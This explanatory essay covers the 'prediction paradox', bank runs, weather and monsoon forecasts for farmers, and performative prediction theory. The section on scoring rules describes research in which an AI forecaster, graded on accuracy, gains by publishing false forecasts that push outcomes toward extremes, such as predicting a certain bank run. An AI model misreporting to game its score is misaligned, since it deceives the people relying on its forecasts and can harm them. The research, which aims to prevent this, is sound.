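# The prediction paradox: how AI forecasts extend control over the future and can reduce human agency

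## What the prediction paradox is

The prediction paradox is that people use artificial intelligence to forecast human affairs and gain control over the future, but these forecasts can reduce their control over it. A forecast about people can lead them to behave as predicted, which leaves them less say over what happens. The name comes from *In AI We Trust* (2021) by Helga Nowotny, a scholar of science and technology and former president of the European Research Council, who calls it "the paradox of prediction". More recently, in NPR's *How predictions took over our lives* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote a book on prediction and power, discusses the risks of using algorithms to forecast human lives.

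In this debate, predictive AI means a model trained on past data that outputs a score, probability or ranking for something not yet known, such as tomorrow's rainfall, a patient's risk of a disease or which videos a visitor is likely to watch. Agency is the ability of a person or group to form their own aims, choose among real options and affect what happens, though philosophers dispute the details.

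"Paradox" is a slightly imprecise word here, since the two effects do not contradict each other. A forecast can increase one person's control while reducing another's, or help a person in one respect and constrain them in another. Nowotny grants that forecasts give people back some control, but she is concerned about their other effects.

### Nowotny's argument

Nowotny briefly sets out the argument in five steps in *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, starting with the data. A predictive algorithm extrapolates from records of past events and can at most give the probability of a future one.

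Older social statistics described groups and averages, whereas predictive algorithms make forecasts for individuals. Nowotny borrows a comparison with oracles from the sociologist Elena Esposito, who develops it in *The Future of Prediction*, a chapter of her book *Artificial Communication* (2022). Esposito observes that statistical findings fit no one in particular, because nobody has 1.4 children. People who consulted a diviner wanted to know whether their own marriage would succeed or when to sow their own wheat, and algorithmic forecasts again provide answers to questions of that kind.

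People easily take the third step, forgetting that the output is a probability, when the prediction is about them personally. For example, a model might give someone a 30% risk of a disease. If the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives an X% chance happen X% of the time, about 70 of every 100 people with that score will not get the disease. Someone who takes the score to mean "I will get this disease" ignores the 70% chance that they won't.

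People then credit the system with superior knowledge. Nowotny attributes this partly to the air of objectivity that mathematics lends and partly to opacity, since even experts often cannot follow what happens inside the model. Nowotny's essay *In AI We Trust* (2021), published in *The Montréal Review*, notes that these systems had their most impressive successes, such as chess, Go and protein folding, in well-defined domains with rules. The error starts when prediction moves on to social behaviour, where many people begin to treat the algorithm as an agent with powers beyond human ones and feel that it understands them better than they understand themselves.

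In the last step, people adapt to the future they now expect, and so help to bring it about. For most of history, people thought that gods or destiny had fixed the future. They came to see it as open and partly theirs to shape only in the last few centuries. If behaviour begins to conform to predictions, Nowotny argues, "we risk returning to a deterministic world".

Each step is an empirical claim about what people believe and do, and the argument fails if any step is false. Nowotny herself gives a counterexample, which is that governments were unprepared for a pandemic in 2020 even though epidemiologists had long predicted one. People therefore do not automatically follow predictions, and the argument needs to explain when they do. The argument is also weaker on remedies than on diagnosis. In a review of *In AI We Trust*, Herzfeld finds the book's call for a new ethos in AI research reasonable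 but vague, and complains that it offers little in place of the ethics checklists it criticises.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Nowotny calls the influence of a prediction on behaviour performativity. Computer scientists use the word more broadly. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) define it as the causal influence of predictions on their targets, whether it makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. Their example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a video site that predicts a visitor will like a certain video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. They also describe a self-defeating prediction, in which a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Forecasts that stay correct after people have reacted to them are called self-consistent,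 and mathematicians treat them as fixed points.

Nowotny describes performativity as the power of AI "to make us act in the ways it predicts", which fits the video example but not the traffic example. Showing that a prediction changed what people did is therefore not enough to support the paradox, because they may have done something other than what was predicted. The drivers who cause the traffic forecast to fail are using it to make a choice they could not have made without it.

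Influence on the outcome is sometimes intended. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls it "a feature, not a bug" because the usual reason for predicting things about people is to act on the result. Sometimes the people who order a forecast want it not to come true. Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni (2024), in *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?*, cite crime prevention, where the point of identifying a likely offence is to intervene before anyone commits it.

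### The run on a sound bank

The idea of a prediction that fulfils itself is much older than AI. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave it its modern name, and *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) introduces it with an invented story. One Wednesday in 1932, an unusual crowd gathers at the flourishing Last National Bank because of a false rumour that it is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, and as the queue grows, more people decide to join it. By the end of the next day the bank is ruined.

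Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predictions of the return of Halley's comet have no effect on its orbit, whereas the rumour affected what happened to the bank. He defines the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which makes the false belief come true. Merton calls the result "a reign of error", because the prophet can point to the collapse as proof of having been right all along.

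Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightens the definition in two ways. First, the original belief must be arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have produced a different result. It need not be false, because in many cases there is no settled fact for it to contradict. Second, at least some of the people involved must think their belief reflected reality when it in fact created it. The looser definition given above is more useful for predictive AI, since a recommendation can raise the chance of a click even when everyone understands how. But Biggs's first condition still applies, so showing that a prediction fulfilled itself requires showing that a different prediction would have led to a different outcome.

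*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sets out a simple model of when a bank run can be self-fulfilling. A bank owes its depositors *D* and holds cash *C* and loans *L*, and each dollar of loans will eventually return θ dollars. If nobody runs, the bank can repay everyone as long as θ*L* ≥ *D* − *C*. If a run exhausts the cash, the bank goes into receivership, which destroys a share ρ of the loans' value, and full repayment then requires (1 − ρ)θ*L* ≥ *D* − *C*. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100, cash of 20 and loans of 90, and receivership would destroy a fifth of the loans' value. Without a run, it can repay everyone if θ is at least 80/90, or about 0.89. With a run, θ must be at least 80/72, or about 1.11. Below 0.89 the bank fails whatever anyone believes, and above 1.11 depositors have no reason to panic. Between those values the bank fails only if depositors run, so a rumour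 that it will fail can cause the failure.

Historically, few failed banks seem to have been in that middle range. Correia and colleagues reviewed about 160 years of American bank failures and concluded that runs often finished off banks that were already insolvent but rarely brought down strong ones. Even in the Chicago panic of June 1932, which Biggs identifies as the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed had been weaker than the survivors before the panic. According to a Richmond Fed research summary, fewer than 8% of the banks that failed before federal deposit insurance could plausibly have been solvent and brought down by a run.

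Merton reported that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits. He took the fall as a sign that institutions can break a self-fulfilling prophecy. They probably can, but other banking laws were introduced at the same time, and panics caused a smaller share of the suspensions than his account suggests. Biggs cites an estimate that state deposit insurance in the 1920s halved the suspensions due to runs, which were only a small proportion of the total.

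The mechanism may still operate, and Correia and colleagues allow that runs may matter more in the most severe crises. But a plausible story and a matching outcome are weak evidence that a prediction caused what it predicted. Depositors who ran on a failing bank may simply have been right that it would fail, and a risk score followed by the event it predicted may simply have been accurate.

### Three claims

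The paradox combines three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The control claim is that forecasts give people more control over what happens. Testing it means comparing how people fare with and without the forecast. Weather is the easy case because a forecast does not change the storm, and people warned in time can prepare.

The movement claim is that predictions about people move their behaviour toward the prediction. To test it, researchers must vary the prediction while holding the person's record fixed. They have done this in schools by telling teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, had unusual potential. Biggs reports that under the most favourable conditions these pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than their classmates.

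The agency claim is that this movement reduces someone's agency. The school experiments show why that needs separate evidence. The pupils' scores moved toward the prediction, but a child who ends the year better at tests has, if anything, more options than before. To establish a loss, one has to identify whose options shrank or whose aims were displaced by someone else's forecast.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, report an experiment that only partly fits the last two claims. The experiment offered participants two boxes, one holding a dollar and the other holding either three dollars or nothing, and they could take both or only the second. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the second box held three dollars only if the AI had predicted they would leave the dollar. Since the contents were fixed by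 then, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Still, 41 of 100 participants left the dollar, compared with 26 of 100 who believed that a random wheel had filled the box. No working algorithm was involved, so belief in a predictor was enough to change what people did. But participants did not see the prediction before choosing, so this first result cannot show that they moved toward it. Naito and Shirado do see a consequence for agency, because the supposed prediction may have shaped how participants reasoned even though they were free to take the extra dollar.

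### Four routes from prediction to outcome

A prediction about a person can affect its own outcome by four routes:

- The person hears the prediction and acts on it, like a patient who learns of a high disease risk and starts to live as though already ill.
- An institution acts on the prediction, as when a lender turns down an applicant with a low score.
- A platform arranges people's choices by the prediction, putting what they will probably pick where they will see it first.
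- Developers retrain the model, fitting it again on newer data that its own earlier predictions have helped to shape.

Nowotny's five steps describe only what happens when people hear a prediction and believe it. The other routes do not depend on anyone forgetting about probabilities or overrating the machine. Biggs similarly distinguishes prophecies that work through their target's beliefs from those that work by changing the target's circumstances. A pupil who rejects a teacher's low opinion still learns less if the teacher assigns easier work. Likewise, an applicant can be refused a loan because of a score they never knew existed. Teaching the public to interpret probabilities would do little for that applicant.

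Platforms add a complication because they can make their own predictions come true. In Esposito's example, an online shopping system suggests a product that the customer had not thought of and may never have heard of. If the customer buys it, the sale counts as a correct prediction, even though it would not have happened without the suggestion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering prediction error. Learning fits the model better to people as they are, while steering changes people or their circumstances so that they become easier to predict. It is impossible to tell from a falling error rate alone which of the two has happened.

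Retraining carries these effects into later versions of a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a deployed model influences its environment, which generates new data that developers use to fit the next version. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's predictions shape the data people later use to judge or train it. Esposito points out that a recommendation system also collects responses only to the items it recommended, so the data don't show how the user would have responded to the others.

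## How forecasts increase people's control

Weather is a good first test of whether forecasts increase people's control, because a forecast does not change the storm. If forecasts increase control anywhere, they should do so here.

### The cost-loss rule

A forecast is useful when it leads someone to a better decision, and the cost-loss rule is a simple way to calculate how much better. Suppose protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*. If the harmful event has probability *p*, going unprotected costs *pL* on average, while protection costs *C* whatever happens. Protection is therefore worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

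Suppose a builder has an unfinished roof. Covering it for a day costs 100, heavy rain on the open roof causes 1,000 in damage, and heavy rain falls on 5% of days. Without a forecast, the builder does best to leave the roof open every day, which costs an average of 50 a day, compared with 100 a day for always covering it.

Suppose a calibrated forecast gives a 40% chance of heavy rain on one day in ten and about 1.1% on all the others. Heavy rain is as frequent as before, since 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.011 is still about 0.05. Covering the roof is worthwhile when the chance of heavy rain is above 100/1,000, or 10%, so the builder now covers it only on the high-risk days. Covering costs an average of 10 a day and rain damage on the other days adds about 10, so the average daily cost falls from 50 to 20. A perfect forecast would cut it to 5. The builder therefore gets two-thirds of the possible saving,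 even though most of the high-risk days have no heavy rain.

The same forecast would be useful only to someone with a threshold between 1.1% and 40%, because no one else would act differently after seeing it. If covering the roof cost 500, the threshold would be 50% and the builder would never cover it. If it cost 5, the threshold would be 0.5% and the builder would always cover it.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If it rained after only 8% of the forecasts that gave a 40% chance of rain, the builder would be paying 100 to avoid an average loss of 80. In *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026) found that the forecasts they tested were systematically overconfident in this way at higher probabilities. Those forecasts were of false starts to the Indian monsoon, when a dry spell follows the early rain.

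### More accurate hurricane forecasts

AI has recently made hurricane forecasts more accurate. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes 2025 as the season when AI weather models matured. That year the US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts, began using a model from Google DeepMind. A hurricane researcher quoted in Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) said that by the end of the season the model was one of the best at predicting both the path and the strength of storms.

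The model did even better in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared track errors (the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions) using data from a former branch chief at the Center. By early September, DeepMind's model had been more accurate than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It had also been more accurate than the Center's own track forecasts. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would move toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would move toward the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

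All of this evidence is about forecast accuracy. A smaller track error should let officials warn a shorter stretch of coast and give the people there more time, but that gain depends on how officials and residents use the forecast. Track errors don't measure whether more people got out of the storm's path or whether fewer evacuated unnecessarily.

### What farmers did with a monsoon forecast

The best evidence about decisions and welfare comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Telangana. Farmers there have to decide what to plant, and how much, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. A late monsoon lowers yields, especially for cotton. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered a forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against late rain, and 100 to a control group. The forecast came about 40 days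 before the rains and used a statistical method that predates the current AI weather models. The method would have predicted the monsoon's arrival to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years.

The researchers measured beliefs by asking each farmer to spread ten beans over the two-week periods in which the monsoon might start. In 2022 the forecast was for an average start, and the rains came as predicted. The forecast was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected it late. Afterwards, farmers' beliefs in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date than those in the control villages.

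Compared with control farmers with similar prior expectations, farmers who got bad news cultivated 22% less land. Those who got good news cultivated 21% more, spent 31% more on inputs such as fertiliser and labour, and were 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers who had expected an average monsoon changed little.

The same forecast thus moved farmers in opposite directions, depending on what they had been planning. This is quite unlike the conformity that worries Nowotny. The farmers used a prediction about rain to correct their own plans, and they did not simply adopt it. On average, their new beliefs fell between the forecast and what they would otherwise have thought.

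The forecast also modestly improved welfare. Food consumption per person rose by 7%, and an index that also covered assets, savings and other spending rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Farm profits did not clearly rise, even among farmers who got good news. These farmers had planted more, so they had more to lose when floods hit many of the villages in July. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those with good news increased their output by 57%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and the profit estimates remained very uncertain.

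A useful forecast can also be unpleasant to receive. In an earlier version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (2024), Burlig, Jina and colleagues reported that mental health worsened among farmers whose forecast was bad news. According to an article on the University of Chicago's website, early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, but the Telangana results do not support an effect that large.

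### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they designed the forecasts, starting with what a farmer already knows. Around 18°N, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after June 26. But a farmer who can see that it has not started by June 26 should put the chance higher, and the researchers' statistical model of such a farmer's expectations gives 42%.

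At longer ranges the AI weather models could not beat this baseline on their own, so the team sent out forecasts that blended two of them with the statistical model. For forecasts a week ahead, the blend's Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, was about 15% lower than the baseline's. The advantage shrank at longer ranges but lasted out to four weeks. The forecasts also predicted the long pause in the monsoon's advance that year.

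Aitken and colleagues had good reason to set such a high standard. People who combine a forecast with their own knowledge benefit as long as it contains something new, but those who take it at face value benefit only if it is better than what they would otherwise have believed. Excessive trust in algorithms, the fourth step of Nowotny's argument, is therefore a danger even when the prediction is about rain. A forecaster can reduce this danger by withholding forecasts that are worse than the recipients' own judgement.

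They also sent probabilities instead of instructions. A farmer whose family depends on the harvest may decide not to plant when there is a 30% chance of a false start, while one with a secure income from another job may accept that risk. Their thresholds under the cost-loss rule differ. A message that the rains "are not expected" within two weeks would leave out the probability both farmers need, and the ministry does not know enough about each farm to choose for them.

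There is less evidence on what the farmers did than on the forecasts' accuracy. *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (Asia Insurance Post, 2025) reports that 31–52% of farmers in telephone surveys in two states said they had changed their planting decisions, though some might have done so anyway. *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* (Precision Development) describes a randomized comparison in the state of Odisha that varied whether farmers got voice calls as well as text messages. That comparison can show whether adding calls helps, but not what farmers would have done without a forecast.

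India's weather service has since started its own AI-enabled forecasts. They come out every Wednesday and cover 3,196 local areas for up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The Telangana trial makes it plausible that forecasts like these improve farmers' lives, but it tested a different forecast, which farmers received in person through a trusted international crop research institute.

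Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should test such forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions, rather than by one season's yields or profits. If drought is forecast, a farmer may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less on average, and will then harvest less if the rain turns out to be good. This is a fair point, but a changed decision is evidence of more control only when there is separate reason to think that the information was good and that people understood it correctly. In Naito and Shirado's two-box experiment, belief in a predictor also changed people's decisions, and it cost many of them a dollar.

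### Cash before a flood

A flood forecast is of limited use to a household that cannot afford to prepare, so some aid agencies use forecasts to decide when to send money. They set a threshold in advance and pay when the forecast probability of a flood passes it. The agency is applying the same cost-loss rule on behalf of thousands of households.

In July 2020, the UN World Food Programme used a flood forecast to send cash to more than 23,000 very poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, five days before the flood peaked. Each payment covered about two weeks of food spending. *The importance of being early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues) compared recipients with similar households that got no cash. More of the recipients moved family members and livestock to safety and stocked up on food. They lost fewer assets and were still better off three months later. The forecast led to payments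 that helped households prepare, whereas Véliz argues for preparation over prediction.

Cash might help any poor household whenever it comes, and the researchers acknowledge in an article for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that they did not compare early cash with cash after the flood. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in a randomized trial covering 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Everyone in the main comparison got a flood warning and the same sum as others in their country. Some villages received the money within days of the forecast trigger and others a month or more after the flood's peak.

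A few weeks after the flood, households with early cash scored 2.4% higher on a measure of food consumption and 6.8% lower on an index of how much they resorted to coping measures when food was short. Their symptoms of depression and anxiety were 0.10 standard deviations lower, and their life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. Most of these differences disappeared once the other villages had received their money. The early cash had helped households during the worst weeks, with no measurable loss later.

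This is good evidence about welfare, but it mainly supports paying people faster. In Nepal the first payments went out two days after the peak, too late to pay for an evacuation. The trial also did not test the main risk of acting on a forecast, which is paying the wrong people. The researchers chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, so the results do not account for money sent to places that stay dry or for flooded places that receive none.

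### Why a good warning can look like a false alarm

Predicting a hurricane's path does not change where the hurricane goes, but it can help people reduce the damage. A forecast that a hurricane will kill 200 people in a town may lead the residents to leave, which would make the forecast wrong. A self-defeating forecast like this is desirable because it helps people avoid the deaths it predicts.

This makes warnings hard to judge by their results. Suppose the builder follows the forecast for 1,000 days. On 100 of them the chance of rain is 40%, so the builder covers the roof, and the rain that falls on 40 of those days does no damage. On the other 900 days the builder leaves the roof open, and rain damages it ten times. All ten repair bills will come from days when the forecast chance of rain was about 1%. Someone who checked the forecast against the bills alone would conclude that rain was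 more likely when the forecast chance was low.

You can't use the bills to tell the 60 days when the rain never came from the 40 when it came and the cover worked, but you can with a rain gauge. It is therefore best to check a forecast of a hazard against measurements of the hazard, such as rainfall or river levels, rather than the harm that followed. To find out how much harm a warning prevented, researchers need to compare people who received it with people who faced the same hazard without it, like the households on the Jamuna that received no cash.

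Farmers in Telangana seem to have understood that a correct forecast of when the monsoon rains would start did not guarantee a good harvest. Their trust in the forecast rose over the season, and those hit by the July floods trusted it no less than the others.

### When a forecast adds to someone's agency

A forecast can help people directly only if it reaches them in time. Before the recent programmes, the only widely available long-range forecast of the monsoon's arrival in India was for Kerala, in the far south, where the date has little to do with when the rains reach the rest of the country. It also came only about two weeks ahead, which is late for changing crops or arranging more land. If seed dealers had a better forecast and farmers did not, the dealers could raise prices before a good season, and the farmers might have less control than if nobody had it.

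The recipient also needs options. Burlig and colleagues point out that farmers who lack land, labour or credit may be unable to act on a forecast even if they believe it. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes how the delayed monsoon of 2026 shortened the sowing period for smallholders with little irrigation. A forecast can warn these farmers that the rain will be late, but it doesn't give them another source of water. The early cash in Bangladesh worked because households received it in time to use it, and Pople and colleagues conclude that it gave them more options.

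Finally, the forecast has to serve an aim that the person shares. Storm forecasts usually do, because almost everyone wants to avoid being flooded, but forecasts about people do so less reliably. A patient and a doctor usually both want to prevent the illness that a risk score predicts, whereas a lender uses a forecast of default to protect its own money, even though the applicant wants the loan.

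## How a forecast can change its own outcome

Unlike a storm, an economy can react to a forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this ruled out reliable economic forecasting. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, many of his contemporaries hoped to predict the course of the economy with new statistical methods. Morgenstern objected that any forecast published with enough authority would affect economic activity, which would change the outcome and make the forecast wrong.

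The economist Ludwig von Mises gives an example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will not end in a crash before December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early.

A forecaster could try to allow for this reaction, but people would then react to the new forecast too. Suppose a navigation service publishes the chance that a coast road will jam. Drivers avoid the road when the published chance is high and crowd onto it when it is low, so that the true chance is 100% minus the published one. If the service publishes 90%, the true chance is 10%. If it corrects the forecast to 10%, the true chance becomes 90%, and the corrections can go on forever. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani identify this infinite regress as the source of the belief that correct public prediction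 might be impossible.

But the service can avoid this problem by publishing 50%. The true chance is then also 50%, so the forecast needs no correction.

### Why a correct public forecast can exist

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a published prediction can still be correct after people react to it. They distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps secret and which therefore don't affect the outcome. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year, since voters may drift toward the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public forecast is possible in principle, provided that small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in how people react.

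Let *p* be the published probability of an event and *R*(*p*) its true probability once *p* is public. A forecast is self-consistent if *R*(*p*) = *p*. If *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the true probability, at least one self-consistent forecast exists.

A drawing can prove this. In a square, the published probability runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the true probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve *R* starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. A continuous curve inside the square cannot join those two points without touching the diagonal. Wherever *R* touches it, the forecast is correct after publication. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from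 Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole of *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different curve, with its own correct forecast. Trial and error may not help either. Grunberg and Modigliani rejected a reading of their theorem in which the forecaster catches up with the public after a series of failures, and in the coast road example the forecaster would never catch up.

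Continuity is also a real restriction, because institutions often act on cut-offs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose scores fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose a student is certain to pass with help and fail without it, and the school helps anyone whose forecast chance of passing is below 50%. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a pass, and any forecast of 50% or above leads to a fail, so no forecast is correct once the school uses it.

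Some philosophers rejected the argument. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem: A refutation* attacks Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem, and another critic objected to his use of continuous variables. In a large electorate, though, a forecast that is wrong by one vote is close enough, so it matters little that votes come in whole numbers. Jordan (1980) found a more serious limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. In economies under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

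Morgenstern's claim of impossibility was therefore too strong, although he was right that forecasters cannot ignore the effects of publication.

### Three correct forecasts for the same bank

There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose a bank can repay everyone unless its depositors run, and when a trusted newspaper gives it a probability *p* of failing, the true probability is *R*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Depositors mostly ignore a mild warning and overreact to a severe one. If the newspaper publishes 20%, the true probability is about 10%, and if it publishes 80%, the true probability is about 90%.

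A forecast *p* is self-consistent when 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = *p*. This is true when *p* = 0 or when 2*p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, which has the solutions 0.5 and 1. So the newspaper can correctly publish that the bank is certain to survive, that it has an even chance of failing, or that it is certain to fail.

When the newspaper chooses between these forecasts, it chooses what happens to the bank. The depositors still make their own decisions, but the newspaper determines what each of them expects the others to do. Its record will be perfect whether it publishes 0 or 1, and no one could tell from that record that the other forecast would have been just as accurate.

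The forecast of 50% is correct but fragile. If the newspaper publishes 45%, the true probability of failure is about 42.5%. If it then publishes 42.5%, the true probability falls to about 39%, and further corrections take it toward zero. If the newspaper starts at 55%, the same procedure leads toward certain failure. So a newspaper that only tries to report the latest true probability will save or ruin the bank depending on its first guess.

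Palacio-Vera explains the difference between the traffic jam and the bank run by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a run are trackers. In this model, people also revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, the forecaster's main difficulty is working out what would happen without a public forecast, and the forecaster does not need to know how far people will believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. The difficulty then is getting people to believe the forecast. A trusted forecaster may therefore have the most influence when the outcome is hardest to predict without a public forecast.

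### Why accuracy can reward a false forecast

When forecasts affect outcomes, paying forecasters only for accuracy can reward them for publishing something false.

Suppose investors read a forecast that a start-up has a chance *p* of surviving the year, and their response makes its true chance *R*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. If the forecast is 0, they hold back, and the true chance is 0.2. If the forecast is 1, the true chance rises to 0.8. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

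Suppose the forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and failure as 0. The expected penalty is *R*(1 − *R*) + (*R* − *p*)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when survival and failure are equally likely. The second is the added penalty for publishing a forecast *p* that differs from the true probability *R*.

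| Published forecast | True probability | Cost of unpredictability | Cost of misreporting | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecaster can lower the expected error by publishing a false forecast of 0 or 1, because an extreme forecast makes the start-up's fate easier to predict. The expected error simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5, so the only honest forecast gets the worst score. Both extremes have the same expected error, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the one that helps the start-up to the one that harms it.

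When a forecast can influence its own outcome, this undermines a standard method of keeping forecasters honest. A strictly proper scoring rule grades probabilities so that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error works this way when the true probability is a fixed *q*, because the expected penalty for reporting *p* is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)², and the forecaster can affect only the second term. If the forecast influences the outcome, *q* depends on *p*, so the forecaster can affect both terms.

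Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that other scoring rules have the same problem. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent but a different forecast scores better. They also show that if the reaction curve is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

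Close to the honest forecast, a small misreport adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, while its influence on the event can reduce the penalty by much more. Suppose the start-up's true chance is 0.1 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the published forecast, so that the self-consistent forecast is 25%. Publishing 24% instead lowers the true chance to 24.4%. The misreporting adds less than 0.00002 to the expected penalty, but the event becomes more predictable, which reduces the penalty by about 0.003.

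Oesterheld and colleagues also describe an AI that forecasts bank runs for a newspaper. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that the true chance of a run would match the forecast once it was published. Their formula implies that an AI penalized by squared error would do best to forecast a run at 100%. The true chance would then be about 95%, and the expected penalty would be 0.054. An honest forecast of 10% would have an expected penalty of 0.09, although the depositors would surely prefer it.

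The more a forecast can influence the outcome, the more inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event graded by squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound limits the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability to the forecast's distance from 50% times the steepest slope of *R*, the function that gives the true probability for each forecast. If a ten-point change in the forecast never moves the true probability by more than one point, the error is at most five points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear reactions to the forecast, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models, so that figure is not an estimate of how inaccurate real forecasters are.

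Better scoring rules help only partly. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired when an event has two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules need very uneven stakes, such as paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents for accuracy near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error.

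A more promising remedy is to change what the forecaster optimises. The forecaster has an incentive to misreport because it can score better by making the event more predictable. If it instead treats the resulting probabilities as fixed, chooses the best forecast for them and repeats the process, it can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* discusses this approach for an "oracle AI", a system that makes predictions but does not otherwise act. Prediction markets can have a similar effect when each trader is too small to move the price much. Neither approach ensures a good outcome. In the bank example, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both honest, and the starting point may determine which one is reached.

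### Models that score many people

The forecasts discussed so far were each a single public number. A machine learning model gives different scores to thousands of people, and most of them may never see their own. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to this case and founded the field of the same name.

In place of the curve *R*, the theory uses a distribution map. For a model with parameters θ, the map gives *D*(θ), the pattern of people's characteristics and outcomes that will appear once someone deploys that model. A lender's model, for example, can change both. Applicants with high predicted risk may have to pay higher interest, which makes default more likely, and other applicants may rearrange their finances to get a better score. The theory assumes that a model produces the same pattern whenever it is deployed, which is a simplification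 because people remember earlier models and learn how to respond to them.

Let Risk(θ, *D*) be the average error of model θ on data *D*. Perdomo and colleagues define two ways in which a model can be good:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on the data that it produces itself. In symbols, θ minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θ*)) at θ = θ*, where θ* is the stable model.
- A model is performatively optimal if its error on its own data is lower than, or equal to, every other model's error on the data which that other model would produce. It minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

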